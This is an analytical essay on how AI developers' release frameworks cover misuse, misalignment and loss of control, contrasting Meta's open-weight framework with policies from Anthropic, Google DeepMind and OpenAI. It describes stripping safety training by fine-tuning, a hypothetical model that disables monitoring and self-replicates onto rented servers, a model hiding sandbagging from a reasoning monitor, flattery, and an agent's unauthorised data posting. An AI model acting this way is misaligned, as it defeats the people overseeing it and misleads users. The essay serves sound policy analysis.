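# Misuse-only scope in open-weight developers' release frameworks

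## What a release framework decides and which harms it can cover

A release framework is a developer's written set of rules for deciding whether it may develop, deploy or publish an AI model, and on what conditions. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research non-profit that evaluates advanced models, counted twelve companies that had published such policies. Many of these companies keep their strongest models on their own servers, and customers use them through an app or a programming interface (API). Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds to an input, so anyone can download, run and modify it. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source" because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in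 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

The two most detailed sets of safety criteria for open-weight releases in 2025 were Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February, and OpenAI's worst-case tests of its gpt-oss models, published in August. Both focused on people misusing a model for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons, and contained little about models that act against the intentions of their users or developer.

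### What publishing the weights changes

A company that finds a fault in a model on its own servers can patch or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After the release, outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because existing copies would keep working even if it stopped offering the weights. When the survey appeared, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

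Developers of closed models also tend to run classifiers that screen prompts and answers, and their staff can search the logs for abuse and close accounts. An open-weight developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it out.

The remaining safeguards are inside the weights, chiefly training to refuse harmful requests. Users can remove these too, usually by fine-tuning, which means briefly training the model further on chosen examples. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams attacked the best tamper-resistant models, the protection lasted only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even an attack that needs thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Thousands of text models with their safeguards trained away are already circulating, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for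 making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The largest models are harder to abuse in this way, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and some expertise. But Tse and colleagues note that one capable team can strip the safeguards and republish the modified model, and people with no particular skill can then download it.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe a partial exception in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Commercial hosts that serve open models to customers know which models they are running and could cooperate with developers on monitoring, but nobody can do this for a copy on a private machine.

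Closed release does not fully prevent misuse either. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and customers have used such services to remove a model's safety training. The properties that make open weights hard to police also produce their benefits. Outside researchers can study an open model's internals instead of relying on the developer's account of its behaviour, and a hospital can use the model without sending patient data to another company.

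Developers have published little about how they handle the risks. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most popular 2025 open-weight release from each of the ten organisations whose models people download most. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or releasing the model in stages. Only OpenAI reported tampering with its own model, gpt-oss, before release to find out how dangerous it could become. Casper and colleagues note that developers may do more than they report.

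### Misuse, misalignment, autonomy and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with a model's help. A fraudster who has a model write thousands of personalised phishing emails is misusing it, and the model is doing what the fraudster asked.

Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developer or user did not intend. The flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI recalled, is a mild case, and it shows that recall can address a model's own bad disposition as well as criminal misuse. Harvey (2026), in *This Week in AI*, described another case at Meta, in which an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) reportedly posted an unauthorised analysis of company and user data on an internal forum and triggered a serious security incident.

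Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out long tasks, including AI research, without human direction. For example, an autonomous agent might receive a programming project in the evening and write, test and repair the code by morning. This ability is useful and people pay for it, but safety policies include it because it makes other risks more serious. An autonomous model can do more for a criminal, and can get further on its own before anyone notices that something has gone wrong.

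Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. The wording follows Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 successor to its first framework. A hypothetical example is a system that disables the software monitoring it, copies itself onto computers its operators cannot reach, and earns money to keep those computers running.

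It is common to treat these harms separately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. This works well for organising chapters, but real cases can fall into more than one category, and open weights make that easier.

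Suppose someone downloads an open-weight agent, trains away its willingness to accept shutdown, gives it a server account and some money, and tells it to keep itself running by any means. This is misuse because the person did it deliberately. The agent may later do things its owner did not foresee and cannot stop, which would make this a loss-of-control problem as well. A developer that tests only for help with weapons and hacking would catch this case if the agent needed to hack, but might otherwise miss it.

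Modifications can also be dangerous when no one intends harm. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can erode a model's safety training.

Testing also depends on the distinction between capability, which is what a model can do when pushed, and propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. Meta's 2026 framework treats the ability to recognize an evaluation as a capability, and whether a model complies with being shut down as a propensity.

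For misuse, a developer that publishes weights can largely ignore the model's propensities, because the attacker supplies the motive and can train away any reluctance in the model. Propensity matters more for misalignment, because a model that could disable its monitors but never tries is much less worrying than one that does try. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reflects the same split. Its entry on open-weight safety lists worst-case misuse testing among the priorities, while a separate entry on loss of control calls for assessing both the capabilities and the propensities that could undermine human control.

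Propensity is also harder to measure than capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour under test is weaker evidence than it used to be. With open weights, the measurement also describes only the copy that the developer released, which other people will retrain. According to Casper and colleagues, removing a whole scientific field from the training data can produce fairly durable safeguards, whereas filtering aimed at simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. So a developer has some hope of withholding a capability from everyone who downloads its model, but much less hope of controlling how the model will tend to behave.

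### From a risk domain to a decision

Frameworks differ considerably in detail, but most follow a similar chain of steps, which Meta's 2026 document describes clearly. In the chemical and biological domain, for example, Meta names catastrophic outcomes, one of which is that people of low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact.

Meta then describes threat scenarios for each outcome, which are ways a model could help bring it about. For this outcome, one scenario is that a small group of such people gains enough scientific ability to succeed at complex laboratory work. Meta next lists capabilities that would make the scenario possible, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to explain technical material clearly to non-experts.

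Testers may measure those capabilities with automated question sets, red-teaming (in which experts try to draw dangerous help out of the model) or uplift studies, which examine how much further people get with the model than without it. They typically test a version without its safeguards. If the results indicate that releasing the model could substantially contribute to the scenario, the model reaches the "high" threshold. Meta may then deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

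A framework's choice of domains probably matters more than its thresholds, although the thresholds get most of the attention in debates. If nobody has written a scenario for a kind of harm, the framework has no test or threshold for it, and so gives the developer no reason to withhold the model because of that harm.

Open release also affects the later steps. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could get it to do by fine-tuning it, and should set a lower danger threshold than for a closed model. Malicious fine-tuning follows the same reasoning. A developer deliberately trains its own model to be as dangerous as an attacker could make it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

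When a model is closed, "deploy with safeguards" covers filters, account checks and monitoring, all of which the company can tighten later. Once the weights are published, it covers only safeguards that still work after someone retrains the model. Developers can give vetted researchers access first, or offer the model through an API for a while, but these measures only postpone the decision to publish.

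### Marginal risk

Developers and researchers often judge an open release by its marginal risk, the risk that it adds to what people can already do with existing tools and models. If a model will explain something about a pathogen that is also on Wikipedia, the explanation may be alarming to read and still add almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for an assessment:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
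2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent and low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, though the latter judgment applies to the models of early 2024.

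How much risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline, which could be web search or a closed model that already has the same abilities. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to twelve months. If that is right, most of what a new open model can do is already available somewhere, although behind an interface that a company controls. Each release can look nearly harmless compared with the previous one while the total risk keeps growing, so Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review the trend as well as each model.

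Kapoor and colleagues wrote this definition for intentional misuse. In a footnote, they set aside AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative. They also warn that their method is not a complete basis for release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The idea could be extended to loss of control by asking whether publishing a model makes that outcome more likely than keeping the model on a server would, but checking what is already on Wikipedia would not answer that question.

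### The Seoul promise and the gap

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, with thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep those risks below the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and did not list which severe risks a framework had to cover.

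Companies have chosen different harms to cover. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Anthropic and OpenAI also cover AI systems that automate AI research, Microsoft covers advanced autonomy, and Google DeepMind has a category for misalignment.

The disagreement continues. Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026 for the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, deliberately leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Yet the red lines they adopt, the outcomes they treat as unacceptable, include loss of control.

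Open-weight developers' release rules covered fewer kinds of harm than the rules for hosted models. One would expect them to cover at least as many, because a company can take down a hosted model if it discovers a month after launch that the model has been deceiving people, but it cannot recall published weights. Why was their scope narrower?

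## Autonomy and misalignment in closed developers' policies, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI keep their strongest models on their own servers, though OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some smaller models (gpt-oss and Gemma). All three have written policies that deal in some way with models escaping human control. These policies address misalignment more than Meta's 2025 framework did, but only partly, because almost all of their thresholds concern what a model can do. Evidence about what a model tends to do usually comes in later, as one way of showing that a capable model is safe enough.

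### Anthropic's research thresholds and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied dangerous capabilities to AI Safety Levels, each with its own security and deployment safeguards. Anthropic tested for autonomy, among other capabilities, using a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it later replaced the original placeholder tasks without first updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether an update was required.

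In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the pace at which more computing power and better methods improve models.

Both thresholds measure capability. Crossing the lower one, AI R&D-4, required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had mitigated them. Because this requirement depended on a model's research ability, a less capable model with worrying tendencies would not have triggered it.

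In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It still published a sabotage risk report, which covers the risk of a model working against the people who use or oversee it. Anthropic had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

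Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original, in which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outruns the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

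Version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps with detailed goals, and risk reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a person who had pushed for the change, defends it. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. It also concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally.

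In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. This does not restore the earlier commitment, because a company has that freedom without any policy. Later that month Anthropic added a more substantial check by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request outside review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

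The April update also clarified the threshold for AI-accelerated research. Version 3.0 had described AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic explained that this means doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The company therefore has to judge the pace of progress as well as test individual models.

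In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement concerned the pace of research and was not a finding that Claude had become misaligned.

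### Google DeepMind's test for reasoning that could defeat oversight

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The first version included an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. In February 2025 the company replaced that threshold with an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control.

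Google DeepMind's approach centers on two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which means working out which steps would serve a goal. A capable model might work out that hiding its intentions is one of those steps. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without further safeguards the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches the second level when the company cannot rule this out even if it monitors the model's written reasoning.

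These are tests of capability, so Google DeepMind only has to find that a model might be able to deceive people, whether or not it is inclined to. They can be stricter than tests of propensity, because good behaviour in an evaluation would not exempt a model.

At the first level of instrumental reasoning, Google DeepMind's main safeguard is automated monitoring of the model's reasoning. It said further safeguards for the second level still needed research. It called this approach exploratory, so the commitment was much looser than a fixed rule against release. In September 2025 it added procedures for misalignment risks from models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments.

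### OpenAI splits up "model autonomy"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed model autonomy as one of four risk categories and gave two reasons for including it. Autonomy could help people run large-scale misuse that adapts to attempts to stop it, and a model would need autonomy to copy itself out of the company's systems, improve itself or acquire resources.

A model reached the medium level if it could, for example, rent a cloud server or complete a freelance job. It reached the high level if it could carry out open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase, enough to be a significant step towards self-improvement. It reached the critical level if it could survive and replicate profitably with minimal instruction, escape despite the security then in place, or conduct AI research entirely by itself.

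OpenAI could deploy a model only if safeguards kept its risk at medium or below, and could develop it further only if they kept the risk at high or below. One requirement explicitly concerned propensity. To protect against critical risk, OpenAI needed "dependable evidence" that the model was aligned enough not to begin critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to.

In April 2025 OpenAI split the autonomy category in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). AI Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication moved to a weaker tier, the Research Categories, which also includes sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) and undermining safeguards.

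To become a Tracked Category, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path to severe harm.
- Evaluations can measure the relevant capability.
- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- People could not bring about the outcome with the tools available in about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly remedy it.

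OpenAI says in a footnote that the recent framework from Meta, an open-weight developer, partly informed these criteria for choosing risks. OpenAI still chose a wider set of risks than Meta did.

OpenAI thought self-improvement met the criteria because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in capabilities could have severe and unpredictable consequences. It said the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication were not yet mature enough. This is a reasonable explanation for not having a precise threshold, but it also means a poorly understood danger gets weaker rules while researchers study it.

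A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

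The only specific measure OpenAI lists for High self-improvement is stronger security. Its general rule still requires sufficient safeguards before deployment, but the 2023 policy had barred deployment while autonomy risk remained high. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the new version, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards and controls would be.

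OpenAI's Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI defines two of them, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, as an "ability and propensity", but most of the responses apply only once a model reaches High or Critical in a Tracked Category. At that point, concerns about long-range autonomy call for a report on misalignment safeguards, and the safeguards have to withstand any tendency to undermine them that OpenAI has discovered. For sandbagging, OpenAI is supposed to work around the underperformance or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

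A deceptive model that is weak at biology, hacking and AI research would therefore not need a misalignment report under these rules. Yet OpenAI evidently did not think those three areas covered every route to severe harm, because it defined autonomous replication as a possible route even without any of the tracked capabilities. That weakens the reply OpenAI could make, that such a model is unlikely to kill thousands of people.

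### How OpenAI can show that a capable model is safe

For models that do need misalignment safeguards, OpenAI gives five kinds of claim that could support deployment. It can show that the model:

- cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously;
- applies human values even in unfamiliar situations;
- reliably follows instructions that exclude severe harm;
- works under oversight that detects and stops harmful actions;
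- lacks the access or permissions to cause the harm.

One or more of these can be enough if together they cover every plausible known path to severe harm. So OpenAI may deploy a model without proving it is well aligned, provided it can contain the model. This seems sensible for a hosted model, since evidence about a model's values is often weak and a company may have more confidence in its permissions system.

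Of the five claims, only a lack of capability could plausibly support an open-weight release, because whoever downloads the model controls whether the other four hold. OpenAI would also have to check that the model still lacks the capability after determined fine-tuning.

The framework does cover open-weight releases. OpenAI gives publishing weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment, and tells testers to consider fine-tuning the model if the company plans to publish its weights. But OpenAI describes this fine-tuning as a way to approximate what "threat actors attempting to misuse the model" could achieve. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tested the default model in all three Tracked Categories but adversarially fine-tuned it only for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity.

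OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under the framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group gives recommendations, but leadership can reject them or decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, though OpenAI itself judges whether the change would meaningfully increase risk.

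### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework makes loss of control one of four risk categories and describes three tiers of it. At the middle tier, a model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning. At the highest tier, monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an attempt to evade human control.

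The tiers describe autonomy and the ability to deceive, and OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, but it says it will withhold a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. This document is tied more closely to law than the Preparedness Framework is, but OpenAI still defines the tiers and judges what risk is acceptable. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the document that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

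The events of August made misalignment more central to OpenAI's decisions. An incident involving Hugging Face had exposed weaknesses in the controls around training and evaluation, and OpenAI had early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it sought more evidence of alignment.

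OpenAI also said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. It introduced monitoring that can call in staff to investigate a model's activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. It estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

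OpenAI released Astra on September 3. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI Self-improvement. One self-improvement test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, below the level OpenAI uses as an indication of High capability.

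The same document shows that a model can become better at concealment while apparently becoming less inclined to misbehave. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

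Neither result had a Preparedness threshold of its own. But OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, which is closer to a rule about propensity than anything in its 2025 thresholds. It also began monitoring for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again described alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protections against misuse and misalignment for external deployment.

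### What "covers misalignment" amounts to

METR's comparison of frontier safety policies, discussed above, shows which risks each company includes. Two companies can include the same risk but attach very different consequences to it, so the table compares the main autonomy and misalignment rules.

| Policy | Criterion | Capability or propensity? | Consequence | How binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
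| Anthropic, 2025 | Fully automates entry-level AI research | Capability | Written case on misalignment risks and safeguards | Voluntary commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | AI doubles the overall pace of AI progress | Capability, judged partly by forecasts | Risk reports and safety roadmaps, which Anthropic publishes in any case | No general commitment to pause |
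| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Can reason and act stealthily enough to threaten human control | Capability | Monitoring of reasoning, with research into stronger safeguards | Exploratory |
| OpenAI, 2023 | High or critical autonomy | Capability, plus evidence of alignment at critical | Limits on deployment and then development | Leadership decides; board can reverse |
| OpenAI, from April 2025 | High or Critical self-improvement | Capability | Stronger security at High; development halt at Critical until safeguards exist | Leadership decides; board can reverse |
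| OpenAI, Research Categories | Autonomy, replication, sandbagging, undermining safeguards | Mostly capability; propensity in the last two | Research, and extra requirements mainly for models already High or Critical elsewhere | No release threshold |

In 2025, the closed developers' policies covered more than misuse. They set thresholds for automated AI research or for the ability to evade control, and they included at least some procedure for dealing with a capable model that might be misaligned. None had a general threshold at which a model's tendency to deceive would by itself prevent release. An open-weight developer could have matched their capability thresholds without solving the harder problem of measuring a model's propensities.

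## Meta's Frontier AI Framework, February 2025

On February 3, 2025, shortly before the summit in France, Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, which was narrower than the closed developers' frameworks. It set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for autonomy, automated AI research or the ability to evade human control. Meta also said it intended to keep releasing models openly, so the framework had to explain when Meta would withhold one.

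The framework applies to future models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. It is one part of a larger governance programme, and Meta says it assesses other risks too. Meta may therefore have assessed a risk that the framework leaves out, but the framework doesn't commit Meta to stopping a release because of that risk.

### Six outcomes in two domains

Meta first identifies the disasters it wants to prevent, then the capabilities that could cause them. It argues that capabilities will keep changing, whereas the outcomes people want to avoid tend to stay the same. It also doesn't want to treat a model as dangerous merely for having an alarming capability.

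Three of the six catastrophic outcomes concern cybersecurity:

- An automated attack compromises a well-defended corporate network from start to finish.
- An automated system finds critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can fix them.
- Long-running scams, carried out on a large scale, do widespread economic damage to people or companies.

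The others concern chemical and biological weapons:

- People with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact.
- Highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents.
- Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

Each outcome has at least one threat scenario and examples of the abilities a model would need. Meta left out the detailed steps because it was still deciding how to balance transparency against security.

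One scenario in Meta's framework concerns a common type of fraud in which the criminal spends weeks befriending a victim before asking for money. In the scenario, a model runs the whole operation. It wins the victim's trust, coordinates accounts on several platforms, keeps them from being blocked and moves the money. The scenario also requires all this to cost significantly less than the same services on the black market.

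To do this, a model would have to plan and complete long tasks by itself, using websites and other software. Meta's framework therefore covers autonomy, but as a capability useful to fraudsters. The same skills would help a model find paid work and rent servers for its own purposes, which none of the framework's scenarios cover.

### Four criteria for including a risk

Meta considers only risks that meet all four of these criteria:

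1. Plausible: Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and define at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate.
2. Catastrophic: the outcome would have large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.
3. Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described, at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost, with existing tools.
4. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the catastrophic effects immediately, or there would be no feasible way to prevent them once the outcome had occurred.

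Meta says the criteria make the framework possible to implement and let it base decisions on evidence. The first criterion has practical appeal because a company can't test for a danger it has no idea how to reproduce. But that criterion also determines whether the framework covers a danger at all, and the least understood dangers are the most likely to fail to meet it.

Meta's criteria don't in themselves require a misuse-only framework. Two months later, OpenAI adopted a similar list, partly informed by Meta's, and still made AI self-improvement a Tracked Category. The two frameworks differ in scope because the companies applied the criteria differently and because of how Meta defined a threat.

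### "Uniquely enable" and the three thresholds

Meta first tests whether a model has the abilities a threat scenario requires. If it has all of them at a sufficient level, Meta investigates whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. Meta uses the results to assign the model to one of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Finding | Action | Access to the model |
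|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | It gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable one | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
| Moderate | It gives no significant uplift | Release, with mitigations that depend on the tests and release plan | Depends on the release plan |

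Meta measures uplift, the extra help a model gives compared with existing resources such as textbooks, the internet and other AI models. It has no numerical cut-off for "significant" uplift because it considers the science of evaluation too immature for one. Experts discuss the evidence, and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment.

The line between high and critical is hard to draw in some cases. Criminals can already run long scams, so Meta's scenario adds only full automation and a much lower price. If Meta describes a model as making an existing crime cheaper, the model might count as high and development can continue, but the same model is critical and development has to stop if Meta describes it as the only thing that makes the cheaper version possible.

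A halt in development may also be temporary. Each scenario covers only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so when a model reaches the critical risk level, Meta pauses and looks for other barriers further along the path. If it finds one, it adds a scenario for it and tests again, and the model can move down to high risk. If it finds none, it doesn't develop the model further until it has adequate mitigations. Meanwhile, it promises to protect the model from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

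For open weights, the high threshold is the more important one because external release stops there. Meta says it judges a model in the form in which it plans to release it, so in principle the same model could be rated moderate inside Meta's own apps, where the company controls access, and high as a download.

Meta gives fine-tuning, misuse filters, sanctions screening, geographic blocking and staged release as examples of mitigations. Fine-tuning and filters do little once the weights are public. Screening and blocking work only while Meta controls who gets the model. A staged release gives others time to prepare, but the final release is still permanent. If Meta applied its rule strictly, few of these measures could bring an open-weight model down from high to moderate risk.

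Meta also considers benefits when deciding how to develop and release models below the critical threshold. It acknowledges that benefits are hard to measure and involve subjective judgment. A company could use that subjectivity to justify almost any decision, but Meta's framework limits this by ruling out the release of high-risk models.

### The missing human attacker

The framework's opening is broad enough to include misalignment. It covers catastrophic outcomes that could result directly from developing or releasing a frontier model, and a model's escape from its developer would fit that description.

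The framework's definitions narrow its scope to misuse. Meta defines threat modelling as identifying "how different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to produce catastrophic outcomes. Threat scenarios describe how those actors, who may be states or private groups with high or low skill, might succeed. A model's relevant capabilities are those that would help them. *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, the announcement that accompanied the framework, describes the purpose of threat modelling as anticipating how people might "misuse" Meta's models.

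The framework's definitions in effect exclude misalignment, though no line does so explicitly. If a model causes harm that nobody wanted, there is no threat actor and so no threat scenario. Without a scenario, Meta has no enabling capabilities to test for and no basis for rating the model high or critical risk. In April 2026 Meta added loss of control to the framework and allowed scenarios without human threat actors.

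Meta also says that it concentrates on weapons and hacking because it considers them the most urgent catastrophic outcomes and doesn't want to spread its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks from particular capabilities" that its technology may not plausibly present. It doesn't name these risks. They probably include autonomous replication, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written thresholds for it, but this is an inference.

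The framework allows Meta to add outcomes in "entirely novel risk domains". Meta promises periodic workshops where experts look for new outcomes and scenarios, and extra threat modelling before it builds a model likely to go well beyond the frontier. An expert could have raised loss of control at a workshop, but to include it, Meta would have had to change its definition of a threat scenario as well as add to its list of outcomes.

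The framework includes two concerns related to misalignment, one of which is deception. Meta mentions it as a capability that could make test results unreliable, and responds by building a testing environment that gives accurate results. If testers found that a model was deceiving them, they would have a reason to distrust its cyber or biology scores, but the framework sets no threshold for the deception itself. In the same month, Google DeepMind set thresholds for the ability to deceive.

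When Meta prepares a model for testing, it tries to account for the tools that a particular attacker might use to make the model more capable. It says it also considers abilities, "such as automated AI R&D", that could increase the potential for such enhancements. For instance, an attacker might use a model's research skills to improve its hacking. Meta set no limit on the research ability itself, even if its own staff could use it to develop more powerful models faster.

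### A model that copies itself and pays its own bills

Suppose a model copies its weights onto rented servers and earns money online to pay the rent. Nobody asked it to do this, and its developer can't find all the copies. This case falls outside Meta's definition because it has no threat actor. If Meta waived that requirement, only its four criteria would apply.

Whether the example is plausible depends on how much detail Meta requires about the path to catastrophe. Testers can simulate renting a server, copying files and completing paid work. It is much harder to simulate how a few self-supporting copies would lead to a worldwide disaster, and it is unclear whether they would commit fraud, attack computer networks or just keep doing odd jobs. Meta requires an identifiable causal pathway to the catastrophe, although only one part of it has to be testable. The example passes if Meta's experts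 accept a rough account of the later steps, but fails if they want each step spelled out. The passage about theoretical risks suggests that Meta would have been strict.

The example as it stands also fails the "catastrophic" criterion, because a program that translates documents and spends its earnings on computing power has not devastated anyone, though it may be alarming. To meet the criterion, someone would have to add an outcome, such as mass fraud or attacks on essential services, or argue that a growing population of uncontrollable systems is itself a catastrophe. The second option requires judging what people lose when they lose control, before there are any casualties.

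"Net new" is easier to satisfy. The outcome was new if described as software that supports itself indefinitely by finding different kinds of paid work and adapting when people try to shut it down. No software available in February 2025 could do that, though computer worms already copied themselves and criminals already made money from networks of hijacked machines.

The harm would probably build up slowly, so the example would have to meet the last criterion by being irremediable. Cloud companies could close accounts and banks could freeze payments, but the copies might move to less cooperative companies. Open weights strengthen the case that the harm is irremediable, because even if people deleted every runaway copy, anyone could start again from the published file.

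The "plausible" and "catastrophic" criteria therefore exclude the simplest version of the example, and the last criterion might too. These exclusions depend on judgments about how completely someone has to trace a disaster in advance, what counts as a disaster, and how well defenders would respond. In April 2025, OpenAI also left replication out of its Tracked Categories but kept it as a Research Category. Meta had no similar category for risks it considered possible but poorly understood.

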